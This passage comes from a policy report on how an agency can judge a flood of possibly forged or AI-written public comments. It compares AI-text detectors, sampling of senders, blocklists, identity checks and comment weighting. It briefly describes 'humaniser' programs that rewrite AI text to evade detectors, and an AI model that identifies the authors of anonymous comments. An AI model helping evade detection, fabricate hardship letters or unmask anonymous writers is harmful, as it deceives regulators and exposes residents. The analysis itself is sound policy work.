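Sharing centres would have been little help to the air district, which had 20,000 emails and no reason to think another agency had seen the same campaign. Using an AI-text detector instead would have risked silencing residents. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human writing and all the emails were genuine, discarding the flagged ones would have excluded 200 people.

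In tests, the best detectors now wrongly flag far fewer than 1% of human-written texts. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran several detectors on 9,687 English documents known to be written by people. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, flagged none of them. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given a simple prompt, flagged one. Both caught about 97% of texts written entirely by AI. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, though the finding that cheaper general models have caught up does not favor the company. Even with no errors in 9,687 documents, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.03%, or six letters in 20,000.

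Letters to a regulator are probably harder to judge than the test documents, for several reasons.

Detectors make more errors on unfamiliar text. Gemini flagged 0.5% of recent news articles that Pangram considered human, though some of those articles may have been AI-written. At that rate, it would flag 100 of 20,000 genuine letters. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that detectors set to a 1% error rate on benchmarks made more errors on real web pages. The errors clustered on particular sites, probably because something in those sites' templates set off the detector. Advocacy letters often start from a template too, so a detector could flag thousands of genuine letters at once if the template's wording looked like AI.

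Many people also use AI to polish what they write. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026), a model improved the prose of 642 published abstracts, and detectors flagged 38% to 80% of the polished versions as AI, depending on the detector and the age of the abstract. If 6,000 of the 20,000 residents had asked a chatbot to tidy their letters, a detector with those rates would flag between about 2,300 and 4,800 of them. That is far more than 200, and the flags would not be errors, since AI did help with the wording. Error rates also depend on which labels count as a flag. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), detectors made very few errors on essays from before ChatGPT when only the "AI" label counted, but one detector's error rate rose about tenfold when its "mixed" label also counted and the confidence threshold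 was lower.

People writing in a second language have had particular reason to worry about AI-text detectors. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. Schnell warns that this result may not apply to current systems, and it probably doesn't apply to the best ones.

A dishonest campaign can easily get past a detector. Karr and colleagues also ran the AI-written abstracts through a "humaniser", a program that rewrites text to avoid detection, and the detectors then caught fewer than 4% of them. They tested an older version of Pangram, so newer versions may do better. But a detector used in this way would mostly catch honest people who had some help from AI.

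Detectors are more useful on a forum that bans undisclosed AI, because there it matters whether AI wrote a comment. In the earlier example of a 2,000-member forum, a detector with a 2% error rate wrongly flagged about 40 members. At 0.5% it would wrongly flag about ten, and at 0.01% probably nobody. But the test documents averaged about 750 words, while a comment about a homeless shelter may have 40, which gives a detector much less text to analyze. A moderator could reasonably respond to a flag by checking the account's history, but should not ban anyone based on the flag.

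### Asking the senders

The air district needed to know whether residents had agreed to the letters, and the cheapest way to find out is to ask some of them. The district did write to 172 people, but only five replied. Suppose it had written to 400 senders chosen at random and 100 had answered, 60 of them saying that they never sent the letter. The estimate is then 60%, and the usual margin of error is

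1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.10,

so the true share would be somewhere between about 50% and 70%, if the people who replied were typical. The calculation barely depends on how many letters arrived. A sample of 100 replies is about as informative for 200,000 letters as for 20,000.

The people who replied may well not be typical, and the margin of error doesn't account for that. The share of false letters in the sample would be 15% if all 300 people who didn't answer had written their letters, and 90% if none of them had.

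Following up with the senders who didn't reply would fix this, but sending more emails would not. Suppose staff picked 50 of those 300 at random, reached all of them by phone or post, and 20 denied writing. At that 40% rate, about 120 of the 300 probably didn't write their letters. Adding the 60 who had already denied writing gives 180 out of 400, or 45%, give or take about 11 points. That is 15 points lower than the estimate without the follow-up.

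The table compares the costs, assuming that staff time is $50 an hour, a reply takes three minutes to process and a phone call takes ten. The detector fees use the prices Desai and colleagues give for documents of about 750 words, so shorter letters would cost less to check.

| Approach | Cost for 20,000 emails | What the board would learn |
|---|---|---|
| General AI model as a detector | About $540, plus time to check the flagged letters | Which letters AI probably wrote |
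| Pangram | About $7,500, plus the same checking | Which letters AI probably wrote |
| Sample of 400, with 50 follow-up calls | About 13 hours, or $670 | Roughly what share of the letters is false, but not which ones |
| Writing to every sender | About 250 hours, or $12,500, if a quarter reply | The truth about each letter whose sender replies |
| Identity check for every commenter | Software, plus about 670 hours of residents' time at two minutes each | Whether a real person submitted each comment |

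Sampling suits a small staff best. A town clerk with 300 suspicious emails could phone 30 of the senders in about five hours. If all 30 answered and 18 denied writing the emails, the estimated share of disowned emails would be 60%, plus or minus about 17 points. That is imprecise but more than enough to justify telling the council that something is wrong. The check works only if the emails include a phone number or postal address, so a town can make it possible by asking for one when people comment.

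### Lawful speech

Only the forger would object to blocking a forged tax email, but blocking manipulation can restrict lawful political speech. The EU defines foreign manipulation as a "mostly non-illegal" pattern of behaviour, so a centre that lists manipulative accounts may be listing people who have broken no law.

Alliance4Europe proposes acting on tactics rather than content, by removing fake accounts, cloned news sites and paid amplification while leaving opinions up. This rule works well for 279 invented Polish voters. It is harder to apply when real people pick up the same material. French protests in October 2026 began over domestic grievances, but a Russian network of sites then published 4,299 articles about them in 17 languages. A resident who shares one of those articles is still expressing an opinion.

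When Britain announced a National Centre for Information Defence in September 2026, people online called it a "Ministry of Truth". Its remit was still undefined two months later, which probably added to the suspicion. Publishing a rule about which behaviour the centre may act on, and which it must ignore, would be a better response to critics than promising good intentions.

Another common safeguard is to limit such a body to foreign actors, as Sweden does with its agency. This makes abuse by a government less likely, but it also excludes most of the cases small institutions have faced so far. No foreign state is known to have been involved at the air district, on r/ChangeMyView or in the attack on matplotlib's maintainer.

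### Shared blocklists

A shared blocklist can spread one mistake to every site that uses it. In the map of manipulation networks that EEAS published, 86% of the roughly 3,000 channels are "state-aligned", meaning that their behaviour or connections match a state's network but nobody has proved who runs them. EEAS offers the map as analysis, but if a platform used a map like that as a blocklist, most of the entries would rest on association.

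Shared lists could be limited to things that nobody has a right to, such as a cloned newspaper site or an account using a stolen photo. Each entry could carry its evidence and an expiry date, and each site could decide for itself whether to act. Appeals matter on small sites because someone wrongly listed as a bot may be rejected by three local forums without ever learning why. A business whose phone number ends up on a scam list, by contrast, will notice when its calls stop going through and can complain to the phone company.

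### Identity checks and anonymity

Identity checks could exclude people without documents, as well as a tenant complaining about a landlord who sits on the council. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, an article on AI and American regulators, Caputo (2026) suggests checking only that a comment comes from a real person. This excludes fewer people than checking names, though some would still give up. Sampling puts the burden on 400 people instead of 20,000. A council can also keep accepting comments on paper or in person from anyone who can't use the website.

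Detectors create a newer risk to anonymity. Desai and colleagues found that, from the text alone, Claude Fable 5.2 could identify the account behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users and who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews. It does much worse with people who have published little, so most residents are probably safe for now. But a town that uses a general AI model to check letters for AI writing could also ask it to guess who wrote an anonymous complaint, and should have a rule against doing so.

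### Weighting comments without excluding them

Caputo would keep AI-assisted comments and weight comments by type. Software would group the comments by the issues they raise, and the agency would answer each issue once. Form letters would count as a sign of how many people care, but not as independent evidence about the facts. The agency would publish the weights and flag near-identical AI letters from a single organisation. He thinks detection tools could help with the weighting, though he calls them "nascent".

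For the air district, this might have reduced 20,000 emails to about a dozen objections, most of them about cost. The board could then have used the sampling estimate to correct the headcount. If 45% of the letters were false, about 11,000 residents really had objected, still a large number, which the board would have been right to consider.

Weighting letters by whether the sender confirms them, and by whether they add a fact that staff can check, seems fairer than weighting them by whether AI helped to write them. Using AI help as the basis would be a mistake, because letters that the detector wrongly flagged would count for less instead of being excluded, and the same people would lose out, including residents who need help with written English.

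A dishonest campaign could adapt to that as well by using AI to give each letter its own invented hardship, such as a heater that broke in January and a $9,000 quote to replace it. Each letter would then look like separate evidence, and staff would have to go back to phoning people to ask whether they had written it.
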